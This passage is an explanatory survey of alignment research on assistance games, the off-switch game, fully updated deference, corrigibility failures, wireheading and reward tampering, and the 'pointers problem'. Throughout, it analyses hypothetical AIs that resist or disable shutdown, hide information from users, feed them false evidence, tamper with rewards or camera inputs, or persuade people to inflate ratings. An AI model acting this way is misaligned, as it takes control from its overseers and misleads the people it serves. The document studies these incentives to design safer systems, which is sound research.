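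A questioner pointed out that the chain might lead to people in a very unlikely future, which the AI would have had no reason to understand. Christiano hoped to limit the chain to people much like the people who would really exist. He found another problem harder. If people in one of these futures realise that something went badly wrong in their past, they have a reason to report that all is well, because if they report the problem, the AI will aim for a different future and they will never exist.

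If people in every possible future favoured their own, the AI could no longer learn from their verdicts that some futures had left them worse off, and it would lose its reason to gather the resources they might need. Christiano saw no way to restore that reason without giving up the separation between the people who judge and the outcome the AI brings about. That separation removes the incentive to manipulate the judges. He expected a worse form of the same problem in designs that rely on the approval of human overseers, who may also rate the world they live in above the alternatives.

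## Do assistance games remove the AI's reason to manipulate people?

Indirect normativity is meant to prevent an AI from influencing the people who judge it. In an assistance game, the AI interacts constantly with a living person, and the game is meant to ensure that the AI has nothing to gain from manipulating that person.

### A reward that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition. A human and a robot act in the same world. At the start, chance draws a reward parameter, written θ, from a probability distribution that both of them know. The parameter encodes what the human wants. The human sees it, the robot doesn't, and it stays the same throughout the game. At each step, both players see the state of the world *s*, choose their actions a_H and a_R, and receive the same reward:

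R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The robot watches what the human does and updates its probabilities for θ. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three premises behind the design: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

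Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the human gains when the robot learns, so the human has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

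Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human acting as if alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. If all values were equally likely at first, its average estimate of θ is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. The human can do better by making one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, but only if the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

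### Why the AI gains nothing by fooling itself

Suppose Anna's assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants soup tonight and a 30% chance that she wants pizza. A correct order is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Ordering soup straight away has an expected value of 0.7, while asking Anna first is worth 1. The assistant could also tamper with its records so that it later became certain she wanted pizza and ordered it, but it now expects that plan to be worth only 0.3. The reward depends on θ, which is what Anna wants, and tampering would change the assistant's later beliefs about θ but not θ itself. The learning process is therefore uninfluenceable in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues.

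The argument covers only the AI's beliefs about θ, so it does not rule out the AI influencing Anna in other ways. It depends on θ staying fixed, although real preferences can change. The standard definition also assumes that both players can see the whole state of the world.

### A loyal assistant may still hide things

Real assistants read logs, files and web pages that their users never open. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) therefore studied assistance games in which each player sees only part of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, they proved that an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly would still sometimes keep information from the human.

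Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would have given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state of the world could produce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding noise, but could not produce the first from the second. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, so interference leaves that human less certain but not misled.

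Sometimes the shared reward favours openness. Suppose an assistant is installing software on a machine that keeps no logs by default, and the installation works half the time. The human can then do nothing, which is worth 0, or run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without logs, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a success, for an expected value of 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures. Earlier work cited by Emmons and colleagues showed that an AI trained on human ratings can have the opposite incentive, because hiding an error message may earn it a better rating.

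An assistant may hide something because it has no other way to pass on what it knows. In another example, a user asks for a list of available versions of a program. The assistant knows which ones work with the user's other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. If five versions are available and two are compatible, a user who picks at random succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible ones, the user always succeeds.

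Removing entries counts as interference when each action is considered separately. But someone who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because it shows which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if interference is judged by whole policies instead of single actions, at least one optimal pair of human and assistant policies avoids it. The assistant also has no need to hide entries if it knows nothing that the human doesn't, or if it can send the human unlimited messages that take no time or effort. Real messages take time to read, and people sometimes misunderstand them.

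An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers, both built for ordinary processing. It would help the assistant to know how much the user values graphics processing, because it will have to make many such choices later. So it gives the user false evidence that one of the machines is built for graphics, and watches which one the user picks. Emmons and colleagues count this as interference even when they judge the assistant's whole policy.

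The user could make the trick unnecessary by agreeing on a code with the AI in advance, such as picking the machine on the left to mean "I prefer graphics". But few people would follow it when they care which machine they get. If the user and the AI can communicate freely in both directions, they don't need the trick or the code.

Human error gives an assistant another reason to interfere. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual would tell the user which is better and by how much, while a short summary would say only which is better. The model assumes that people make more mistakes when less seems to be at stake. It gives the probability of choosing correctly as

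e^x / (e^x + 1)

where *x* is the expected difference in value. With the summary, the expected difference is 4, so the user chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user is almost always right when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when it is 1, for an average of 3.86. The assistant therefore shows the summary, even though neither player has private information.

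Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials of a simulated shopping game to measure how much is lost when an assistant hides things. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees only one quality of each product, while the assistant sees the other quality for some or all of them. The assistant can hide up to four products, and the human chooses from the rest.

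When the assistant had no private information, each additional product it hid lowered the average reward. Hiding products became more beneficial as the assistant's private information increased. When the human chose almost at random, hiding four products was best, which left the choice to the assistant. A more rational human made better use of the visible qualities, so hiding too many products wasted information.

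The trade-off is easy to calculate when the human always picks the product with the best visible quality and the assistant sees the other quality of all five products.

| Products hidden | Average value of the human's choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 |
| 2 or 3 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could simply tell the human all five numbers, the average would be 1.48.

The hiding in these examples serves the human, but a real assistant might interfere for both good and bad reasons. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override them.

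### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to an AI that can disable its own off switch. The AI is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. It can bypass the human and act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. A human who never errs would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The AI prefers to wait because the human's decision is useful information. With such a human, the AI never has a reason to disable the switch, and it strictly prefers to wait whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

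Human mistakes weaken this preference. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

which exceeds 2.8 only if e is below about 0.35. As the AI becomes more confident that the action is good, it tolerates fewer mistakes.

| AI's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a flawless human | Highest error rate at which waiting is better |
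|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.982 | 9.99 | 0.08% |

Sometimes ignoring the human is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on their own, and consider it irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For an AI whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, they derive a general formula for how much better waiting is than its best alternative:

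advantage of waiting = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here μ is the AI's estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of that estimate, which measures the AI's uncertainty. The slope measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. A correction is a decision that overrules the AI's best guess. If the human's decisions don't depend on the action's value, the slope is 0 and waiting has no advantage.

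Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because an AI that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies will defer more often but serve people worse. This loss grows when the AI has more options. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version of the off-switch problem in which the AI estimates the human's preferences from a message. If the human's rationality is limited, uncertainty is again necessary for the AI to leave the switch alone.

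### What happens when the AI has learned enough?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the human's decision about the switch is the AI's only source of information. They acknowledged this as an important limitation, because an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide.

For example, using the numbers above, suppose the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, so waiting is worth 6 − 0.46 = 5.54. The AI could instead disable the switch and study the human's past behaviour, which would reduce the plan's value by 0.1 but leave the AI misjudging the action only 1% of the time. That plan is worth 6 − 0.092 − 0.1, or about 5.81. The AI therefore has a reason to disable the switch while it is only 60% sure that the action is good.

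An AI that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring once it has learned enough, which Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. If the AI can foresee that point, it may resist shutdown well before reaching it.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off. The AI concludes that the blue theory is wrong and considers the other two equally likely. Acting on either one would earn half of the possible value on average, and so would making some of each. If people would achieve more than half of that value on their own, the AI should let them switch it off. With a million theories instead of two, it should let them even if they would achieve only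 a small fraction of the possible value.

But the AI can also refuse to shut down, find out which theory is right and then act on it. This beats every other option because the AI can use the human's knowledge without giving up control. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, they have no way to stop it.

Yudkowsky argues that changing the AI's uncertainty won't fix this. If the AI can learn from human behaviour what it is supposed to want, it can stop deferring once it has learned it. If it can't, it has no reason to defer in the first place. Uncertainty that no observation can remove doesn't help either, because it has no effect on what the AI does, as with the coin tossed in a sealed box.

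Ivan Vendrov does not consider this a strong argument against assistance games. He replied that the AI in the example starts by assigning zero probability to the true human preferences, which no supporter of the approach would recommend. If the AI's prior includes the true preferences, the important question is whether the AI is right that a shutdown would be bad for people. A very capable AI could still be mistaken, perhaps because of a bug, but bugs threaten almost any design. Vendrov was more concerned that developers might select AIs for effective action rather than accurate beliefs. He concluded that fully updated deference combines two other problems: a bad prior and the effort needed to keep an AI's beliefs accurate.

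Paul Christiano largely agreed that the prior matters most, but he drew a less favourable conclusion. Many researchers doubt that anyone can write a learning rule that finds the right values even with unlimited data, so they want an AI that accepts correction, in the hope that it won't need such a rule. Uncertainty can't remove the need for such a rule, because it disappears as the AI gets more data, and the outcome then depends on the rule.

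Christiano still saw reasons for optimism. The point at which uncertainty runs out may be far away. He also understood from a conversation with Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of assistance games, that Russell thought cognitive science might improve fast enough to keep the rules adequate as AI advances. Christiano found this plausible, especially as a temporary measure.

In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell objected that the AI would never become certain of something terrible unless its prior ruled out everything better. A small error in the prior might not matter much either. If the AI pursued a goal that gave people 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably still be far better off than if they had relied on themselves. Russell also doubted that an AI could safely keep running while it learned, since even watching might use scarce resources or get in somebody's way. An AI unsure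 whether people would mind would therefore ask first.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects to find any worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected any learning rule that people can currently write down to end up far from human values. If the designers had left out a line of code, the AI would not let them add it later.

In the table above, an AI that is 99% sure stops deferring at the same point whether it is right or wrong. People lose little from this if its learning rule works, but if the rule is faulty, the AI loses its reason to leave the off switch alone just when people need the switch most. Assistance games give an AI a reason to accept correction while it learns, but they don't protect people from serious errors in how it learns.

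### Errors that the AI cannot see

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single sign error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But in 10% of cases, a programming error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human reveals about θ can change its choice.

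The error and the bad value of θ occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. The reward in the other cases is never more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to follow it.

Carey then supposed that the robot's programming forced it to obey the command. The human could now order the safe action and shut down any robot that took the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But if a detour would prevent anyone from giving the command, the faulty version would take it. Compensating the robot for what it would lose by shutting down, an approach similar to Armstrong's proposal, worked only if the detour left the robot worse off, because the robot would take the detour for even a tiny gain.

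Carey noted that a wrong prior could cause the same trouble. The earlier guarantees assume that the AI has the correct probabilities, so they don't apply when its model of its own goal is wrong.

One proposed safeguard makes the AI follow instructions for a while and check whether its model predicts what the human chooses. If the predictions are poor, it defers permanently. Carey found a case where the AI passes this check but the safeguard still fails. The AI can't tell a better action from a worse one and records both under the same label. The human chooses the better action every time, so the AI's predictions look perfect. It then takes over and performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the AI could ignore shutdown instructions permanently.

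Carey therefore recommends a shutdown module that is small enough for engineers to check thoroughly and that would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. The AI would also need a reason to keep the module intact.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single shared reward with separate rewards in a strict order of priority. The agent considers the task only after satisfying the rewards for safety. The paper proves that no agent that maximises one running total of reward can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment where it can shut down or can rewire its own rewards.

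### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

Even an AI with a correct model may have good reason not to wait for a rational human to decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example in which a user asks an AI to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI has written code for one of the two versions, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

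| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the user should approve the code on version 2.0 and reject it on version 1.0, for an average reward of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI can do better by running old-version code at once and waiting only when the code is for the new version. This gives an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest of any plan. Running old-version code on the new system fails without much harm, so asking first isn't worthwhile. When the AI waits, a user who knows its policy can also infer which kind of code it has.

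If the user knows everything the AI knows, waiting is always one of the AI's best options. The AI never needs to wait if it knows everything the user knows. Garber and colleagues found that, between these extremes, changing what either one knows could have surprising effects. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if the user can see only the first digit of the version number, and the average reward is 1. When the user can see the whole number, the best average rises to 4/3, but the AI runs one of its two kinds of code without asking.

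Giving the AI less information, or letting it send the user a few more messages, can also make it wait less often. But if it can send everything it has observed, always waiting is again one of the best plans.

These plans all assume that the user and the AI coordinate perfectly. Garber and colleagues also considered a user who infers nothing from the AI's decision to wait. Giving such a user more information can lower the average reward, so the AI may have a reason to keep the user less informed.

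In these examples, people lose no reward when the AI acts without asking. But a reward function may leave out part of what people care about, including their wish to stay in control.

### Training an assistant in a simulated game

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *AssistanceZero* scaled them up to building houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The human can see the blueprint, but the assistant has to infer it. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

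A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that hardly built anything, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost it points. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by training a network to predict the blueprint and the human's next actions, and using those predictions to plan. With a simulated human, this assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from about 200 to 158. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

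Real people rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average. They gave 1.7 to an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 to a human expert.

One version of the experiments rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. According to the paper, this might give an assistant a reason to stop the human from building so that it could do the work instead. Sharing the reward removes that reason, because a correct block is worth the same whoever places it.

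*AssistanceZero* argues that the method also removes incentives for deception, because the reward depends on the true goal instead of the human's approval. In Minecraft, the training program can check every block against the blueprint. For chatbots, the paper suggests having one language model play a user with a written task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling only the user, but it would still gain by fooling the judge, so the protection depends on how well the judge can tell whether the task is done.

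The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses. The two models that assumed people act almost optimally predicted people's actions badly and finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Models that only imitated people built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning gave the best results.

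Later work handles this dependence in different ways. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language-model agents that can ask questions. To make its tests more realistic, the paper gives the agent a model of the user that differs from the simulated user the agent has to help.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* solves the game exactly for a class of problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in one step. Its robot interprets human actions, such as choosing to make one paperclip and one staple, as deliberate hints. The paper acknowledges that such a robot may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions, especially about whether the human means to teach it.

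*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who start without a common language and must learn to coordinate over many rounds. In the long run, its efficient methods earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would earn. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share.

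The human's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins, so the proofs don't cover an assistant whose actions influence what the human wants next. The assistant also sees the actual reward after each round, a reliable signal that people's real feedback may not provide.

### Someone else may be answering

Assistance games rest on the assumption that the human's actions come from the human. In the definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human is the player who knows θ, and no variable records who is really acting. If Tom types on Anna's phone, the assistant treats the message as coming from someone who knows what Anna wants and is trying to teach the assistant. A robot that interprets actions as deliberate teaching may trust Tom's message even more than a robot that merely observes behavior.

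The off-switch game shows how an AI might respond if its designers added the possibility of an impostor. Suppose that with probability *f* an attacker answers instead of the human and always makes the wrong decision. In the original example, waiting is then worth 6 − 9.2*f*. If *f* is 0.2, waiting is worth 4.16, which is still more than acting alone, so the AI keeps waiting and lets the attacker decide one time in five. If the game gave the AI a way to make sure that the human was answering, it would give up as much as 1.84 in expected value to do so. When *f* exceeds about 0.35, the AI acts without waiting, even when the real human would have answered.

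An attacker who wants the action to go ahead, whatever its value, is harder to keep out. Waiting is then worth

(1 − f) × 6 + f × 2.8 = 6 − 3.2f

which never falls below the 2.8 that the AI could get by acting alone. Even if the attacker almost always answers, the AI has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch gives people very little protection. How much the AI should believe a suspicious message is the same Bayesian question as in the case of forged evidence.

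If Tom puts the account in his own name, the assistant may play the game perfectly but with the wrong person. The assistant's designers have to decide who counts as the human before the game begins, and the shared reward can't correct that choice.

Several people can also share an assistant. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which people first choose between options for themselves, and the assistant then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person may have a reason to mislead the assistant by choosing something they don't prefer. But they receive what they choose, so lying hurts them more than it would in a survey. To convince the assistant that she hated filling food, Anna might have to eat salad for a week.

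A second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), described a way of learning from such demonstrations that makes honesty each person's best strategy, whatever the others do. It avoids the limitations of strategyproof voting rules, which either follow one person or restrict the robot to two possible outcomes.

Both papers assume a known group of people whose rewards the robot adds together. Someone who joined the group under several names could have their preferences counted several times, even if every demonstration was honest.

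## How can a goal refer to human values instead of to signs of them?

In an assistance game, θ stands for what the human wants, but the engineers who build a real system still have to make its goal refer to that. The system receives only signs of what people want, such as messages, choices and ratings. If its goal refers to the signs, it has a reason to produce them by any means it can find. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists "stable pointers to value" among the problems of robust delegation, which means passing one's goals intact to another agent, which may be more intelligent.

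### Programmers' statements as evidence

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) contains an early proposal. In it, programmers want to give an AI a goal they call "Friendliness", but they aren't sure they can describe it correctly. Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways the AI might understand this goal.

1. It might try to achieve whatever its own concept of Friendliness contains. It could then succeed by replacing the contents with something easier, which is a form of wireheading.
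2. It might try to achieve a particular list, such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's wishes. It gains nothing by replacing the list, because it judges the replacement by the list it has now. But it also has a reason to resist its programmers. If it has three goals and they want to delete one, it expects to achieve all three by refusing and only two by agreeing.
3. It might try to achieve something outside itself that the list attempts to describe. The list is then a hypothesis, and a correction from the programmers is information about whether it is true.

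Yudkowsky calls the third option "external reference semantics" and works through an example. An AI is 90% sure that some action is Friendly, so the action is Friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 equally likely worlds. The programmers say so in 72,000 of those, and they mistakenly approve of the action in 100 of the 10,000 worlds where it isn't Friendly. If the AI hears them approve, its confidence rises from 90% to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86%. If they say nothing, it still rises from 90% to 95.24%, because the programmers are more likely to comment on a bad action than on a good one.

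This AI has a reason to stay in touch with its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, then the plan has an 81% chance of fitting a correct description. Doubt about the description usually lowers the value of every plan equally, but it lowers the value of a plan more if that plan would cut the AI off from the people who could correct it. The off-switch game later used similar reasoning, and both arguments weaken as the AI becomes more certain.

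A goal does not refer to something outside the AI just because the AI attaches a probability to it. An AI might hold several goals at different strengths and adjust them whenever its programmers typed certain words. Yudkowsky warns that its real goal would then probably be the typed words. Everitt and Hutter's value learner, which took its reward signal at face value, had the same fault.

The AI also needs some reason to trust its programmers, and at first only they can give it one. If it later reads about human nature and decides there is a 0.2% chance that bias has distorted everything they told it, nothing they say can raise its confidence above 99.8%. A deliberate lie would do more damage than an honest error. If the programmers were simply wrong about one question, they may still have taught the AI sound methods for finding errors, but if they lied about it, they may have lied about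 the methods too.

### Which causes of a goal are legitimate?

External reference semantics leaves open what Friendliness is and how the programmers would know. Yudkowsky tries to answer these questions with "causal validity semantics", which treats the AI as the product of a chain of causes that may have gone wrong. In his typing analogy, an AI that means to type "friendly" and finds "frq" on the screen deletes the "q", because something outside its plan put it there. Similarly, the programmers' intentions led to a design, the design to code, and the code to the AI's present goals. A typing error, a bug or radiation that flips a bit in memory is an "extraneous cause". If the AI finds that one has altered its goals, it should restore what the programmers were trying to build.

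The AI can also correct the programmers' reasoning. If a programmer calls an action right because of a sound principle and a false belief, the AI should keep the principle, correct the belief and work out what follows.

This rests on a rule that Yudkowsky thinks people apply instinctively: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." Under this rule, a goal produced by a random bit flip deserves no more respect than the bit flip. He admits that the rule is flawed because it has no starting point. Soon after the Big Bang there were no valid causes of anything, so at some stage an invalid cause must have had a valid effect. He replies that applying the rule without limit would also remove every reason for applying it. The AI should therefore use its moral principles as a whole to decide where to stop, though he was unsure about this part.

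The rule deals easily with two of Tom's methods. His forged message is an extraneous cause, and the new name on the account is one too if the makers of the assistant meant the assistant to serve Anna. The afternoon of talk is harder because most of what Anna wants began with something that somebody said or did, and the rule doesn't separate the influences that should count from those that shouldn't.

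In *Re: QUES: CFAI +* (2002), a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky imagined a conversation to show how an AI should apply these ideas. A programmer explains that if the AI's behaviour horrifies its programmers, they probably built it wrongly. Their horror isn't proof, because selfish programmers might be horrified to learn that their AI won't make them kings of the world. The suggested test is whether they would change their minds if they were more intelligent. Until the AI is far more intelligent than people, it should usually give way, because people can probably recover if it obeys mistaken programmers, but not if it defies programmers who are right.

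The AI in the conversation concludes for itself that the programmers are more likely to be wrong if, to get it to agree with them, they contradict what they once taught it about recognising mistakes. This gives it some protection against its own principals. But the test of greater intelligence requires the AI to predict what improved versions of people would think, which brings back the difficulties of coherent extrapolated volition.

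### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares AI designs by who or what evaluates the AI's plans, and when. Suppose Anna rates each dinner out of 10, and her AI assistant is considering three plans. It can order soup, overwrite her rating with a 10 and order nothing, or spend weeks persuading her that any dinner deserves a 10.

| Plan | Rating the assistant will receive | Anna's own opinion of dinner afterwards | Anna's opinion of the plan now |
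|---|---|---|---|
| Order soup | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Overwrite the rating | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade Anna | 10 | 10 | 1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the rating it will receive, so it has a reason to overwrite that rating. This is the easy problem of wireheading. An "observation-utility agent" avoids it by scoring each predicted future with its current utility function, instead of predicting what its scoring device will report later. If that function refers to Anna's opinion of her dinner, it gives overwriting the rating a score of 0.

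But the persuasion plan now scores 10, which is the hard problem. Demski counts assistance games among the observation-utility designs. In their mathematics, persuasion can't change θ, but a real system needs some definition of how much Anna likes an outcome, and most definitions give the AI something to manipulate. An approval-directed agent tries to avoid the hard problem by using Anna's present opinion of the plan.

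Everitt and colleagues analyse the solution to the easy problem under the name "current-reward-function optimisation", and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. Let R_t be the agent's reward function at step *t* and s_t the state of the world. At step *k*, an ordinary learner maximises the first of these sums over future steps, and the modified agent maximises the second:

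Σ_t R_t(s_t)  becomes  Σ_t R_k(s_t)

The modified agent scores every future state with R_k, the function it already has, so unlike the ordinary learner, it can't raise its total by changing the later functions R_t.

People may still change the function later, and the agent can handle this in two ways. One version expects its later self to pursue the new function. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks, this agent avoids the user who would correct it and keeps collecting rocks. Like the second AI on Yudkowsky's list, it is too stable. The other version plans as if its present function would control all its later actions, so it has no reason to protect or change that function. It doesn't avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds as intended. Its indifference depends on some assumptions. For instance, if other agents could read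 its reward function, it might alter the function to convince them that it would cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues call the easy problem reward-function tampering. The hard problem roughly matches what they call feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the feedback that trains or updates its reward function. They class feedback tampering as a kind of reward-function tampering, since it also leaves the agent with the wrong function. The match isn't exact because, when the assistant persuades Anna, its utility function may stay the same while the opinion it refers to changes. Planning with the current function can't remove the incentive to persuade her, because the current function rewards the persuasion.

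### The labelled bridge

An agent can also tamper with the function's inputs rather than with the function or the people. In another version of the grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the goal area, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Demski gives the example of an AI that uses labelled recordings to learn to build bridges. If a classifier of camera images defines its goal, the AI can play a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Its makers can add that trick to the training data as a negative example, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the AI keeps learning after the classifier's training ends.

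The natural remedy is to define the goal over the AI's model of the world instead of its camera images. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed this for agents that must learn their models from their own observations and actions. The bridge-building AI would first learn to predict its surroundings, without reference to any goal, and a separate classifier would then learn which situations in the model contain bridges. The model would represent a video of a bridge as a screen showing moving pictures, so the AI could reject a new trick because nobody has built a bridge.

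Unfortunately, the AI's model also includes the people who label its examples. Instead of "bridge", the classifier might learn "situation that people labelled as a bridge when they trained this system", which always fits the training data at least as well. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get 1% of them wrong. The concept "bridge" fails to predict those ten labels, while the other concept predicts them all. A learner that favours short descriptions might still prefer "bridge", but only if its description is more than about 81 bits shorter, because labels with that error rate favour the other concept by a factor of about 2⁸¹.

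More labels don't help a classifier distinguish bridges from things people label as bridges. One reader compared the problem to ordinary overfitting, in which an AI that has only seen pianos in green rooms learns that a piano needs a green room. A picture of a piano in a blue room corrects that mistake. Correcting the bridge classifier would require an example of a bridge that nobody had labelled as a bridge, but as soon as people label the example, it fits both concepts again.

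Demski proposes solving this by letting people judge the AI's hypotheses using imagined cases. The AI might describe a world in which a bridge crosses a river and nobody is training any AI. People would call it a bridge even though no one in that world has labelled it, so their answer separates the two concepts. This requires the AI to describe situations in its own model in terms that people understand, which is easy for a bridge over a river, but Demski considers it a serious problem in its own right for an AI whose model differs greatly from any person's.

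The fix also doesn't prevent a related mistake. The AI could learn the concept "whatever people would call a bridge if they read a description of it", which fits every answer about imagined cases, including the wrong ones. A commenter feared that an AI with such a goal would create stimuli that would "hack your brain" if you were alive to see them. Demski shared the intuition that there should be a way to explain the mistake to the AI without changing how it gets feedback, but thought that such failures seem to require changing the feedback itself.

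### Values about things that may not exist

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values in general depend on latent variables, which a model infers instead of observing directly. For example, eyes receive light, from which the mind infers trees, cars and other people's happiness. Someone who cares about other people's happiness wants them to be happy, not merely to look happy, and may care about people they will never meet.

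An AI that tries to serve such a person inherits their mistakes if it uses their model of the world, but a better model may not contain the things they care about. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do for this person.

Some latent variables correspond to something real. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict what others are like, so even an AI with a very different model would probably notice the pattern. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as working out when a variable in someone's model corresponds to something in the world or in another model, what it corresponds to, and what "corresponds" means.

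Watching people isn't enough to learn what they value. If nothing a person does will ever affect a certain stranger, the person's behaviour contains no evidence of how much they value that stranger's happiness. Asking people about outcomes can also mislead. Suppose an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds, and in some of those worlds a genocide is taking place in a distant country. People will mark down the worlds where they happen to notice mass graves in news reports, so the AI may conclude that they want genocides to stay out of the news.

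Wentworth doubts that asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would fix the problem, because people can't trace all the effects of an action and may predict them wrongly. An action may not even fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted into premodern people's thinking.

### When the AI replaces its model of the world

The same gap can exist between an AI's old model and its new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its goal would no longer have an obvious meaning.

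De Blanc's method translates the goal by translating states. For each state *s* of the new model, a rule φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state *x* of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the new one is

U_new(s) = Σ_x φ(x | s) × U(x)

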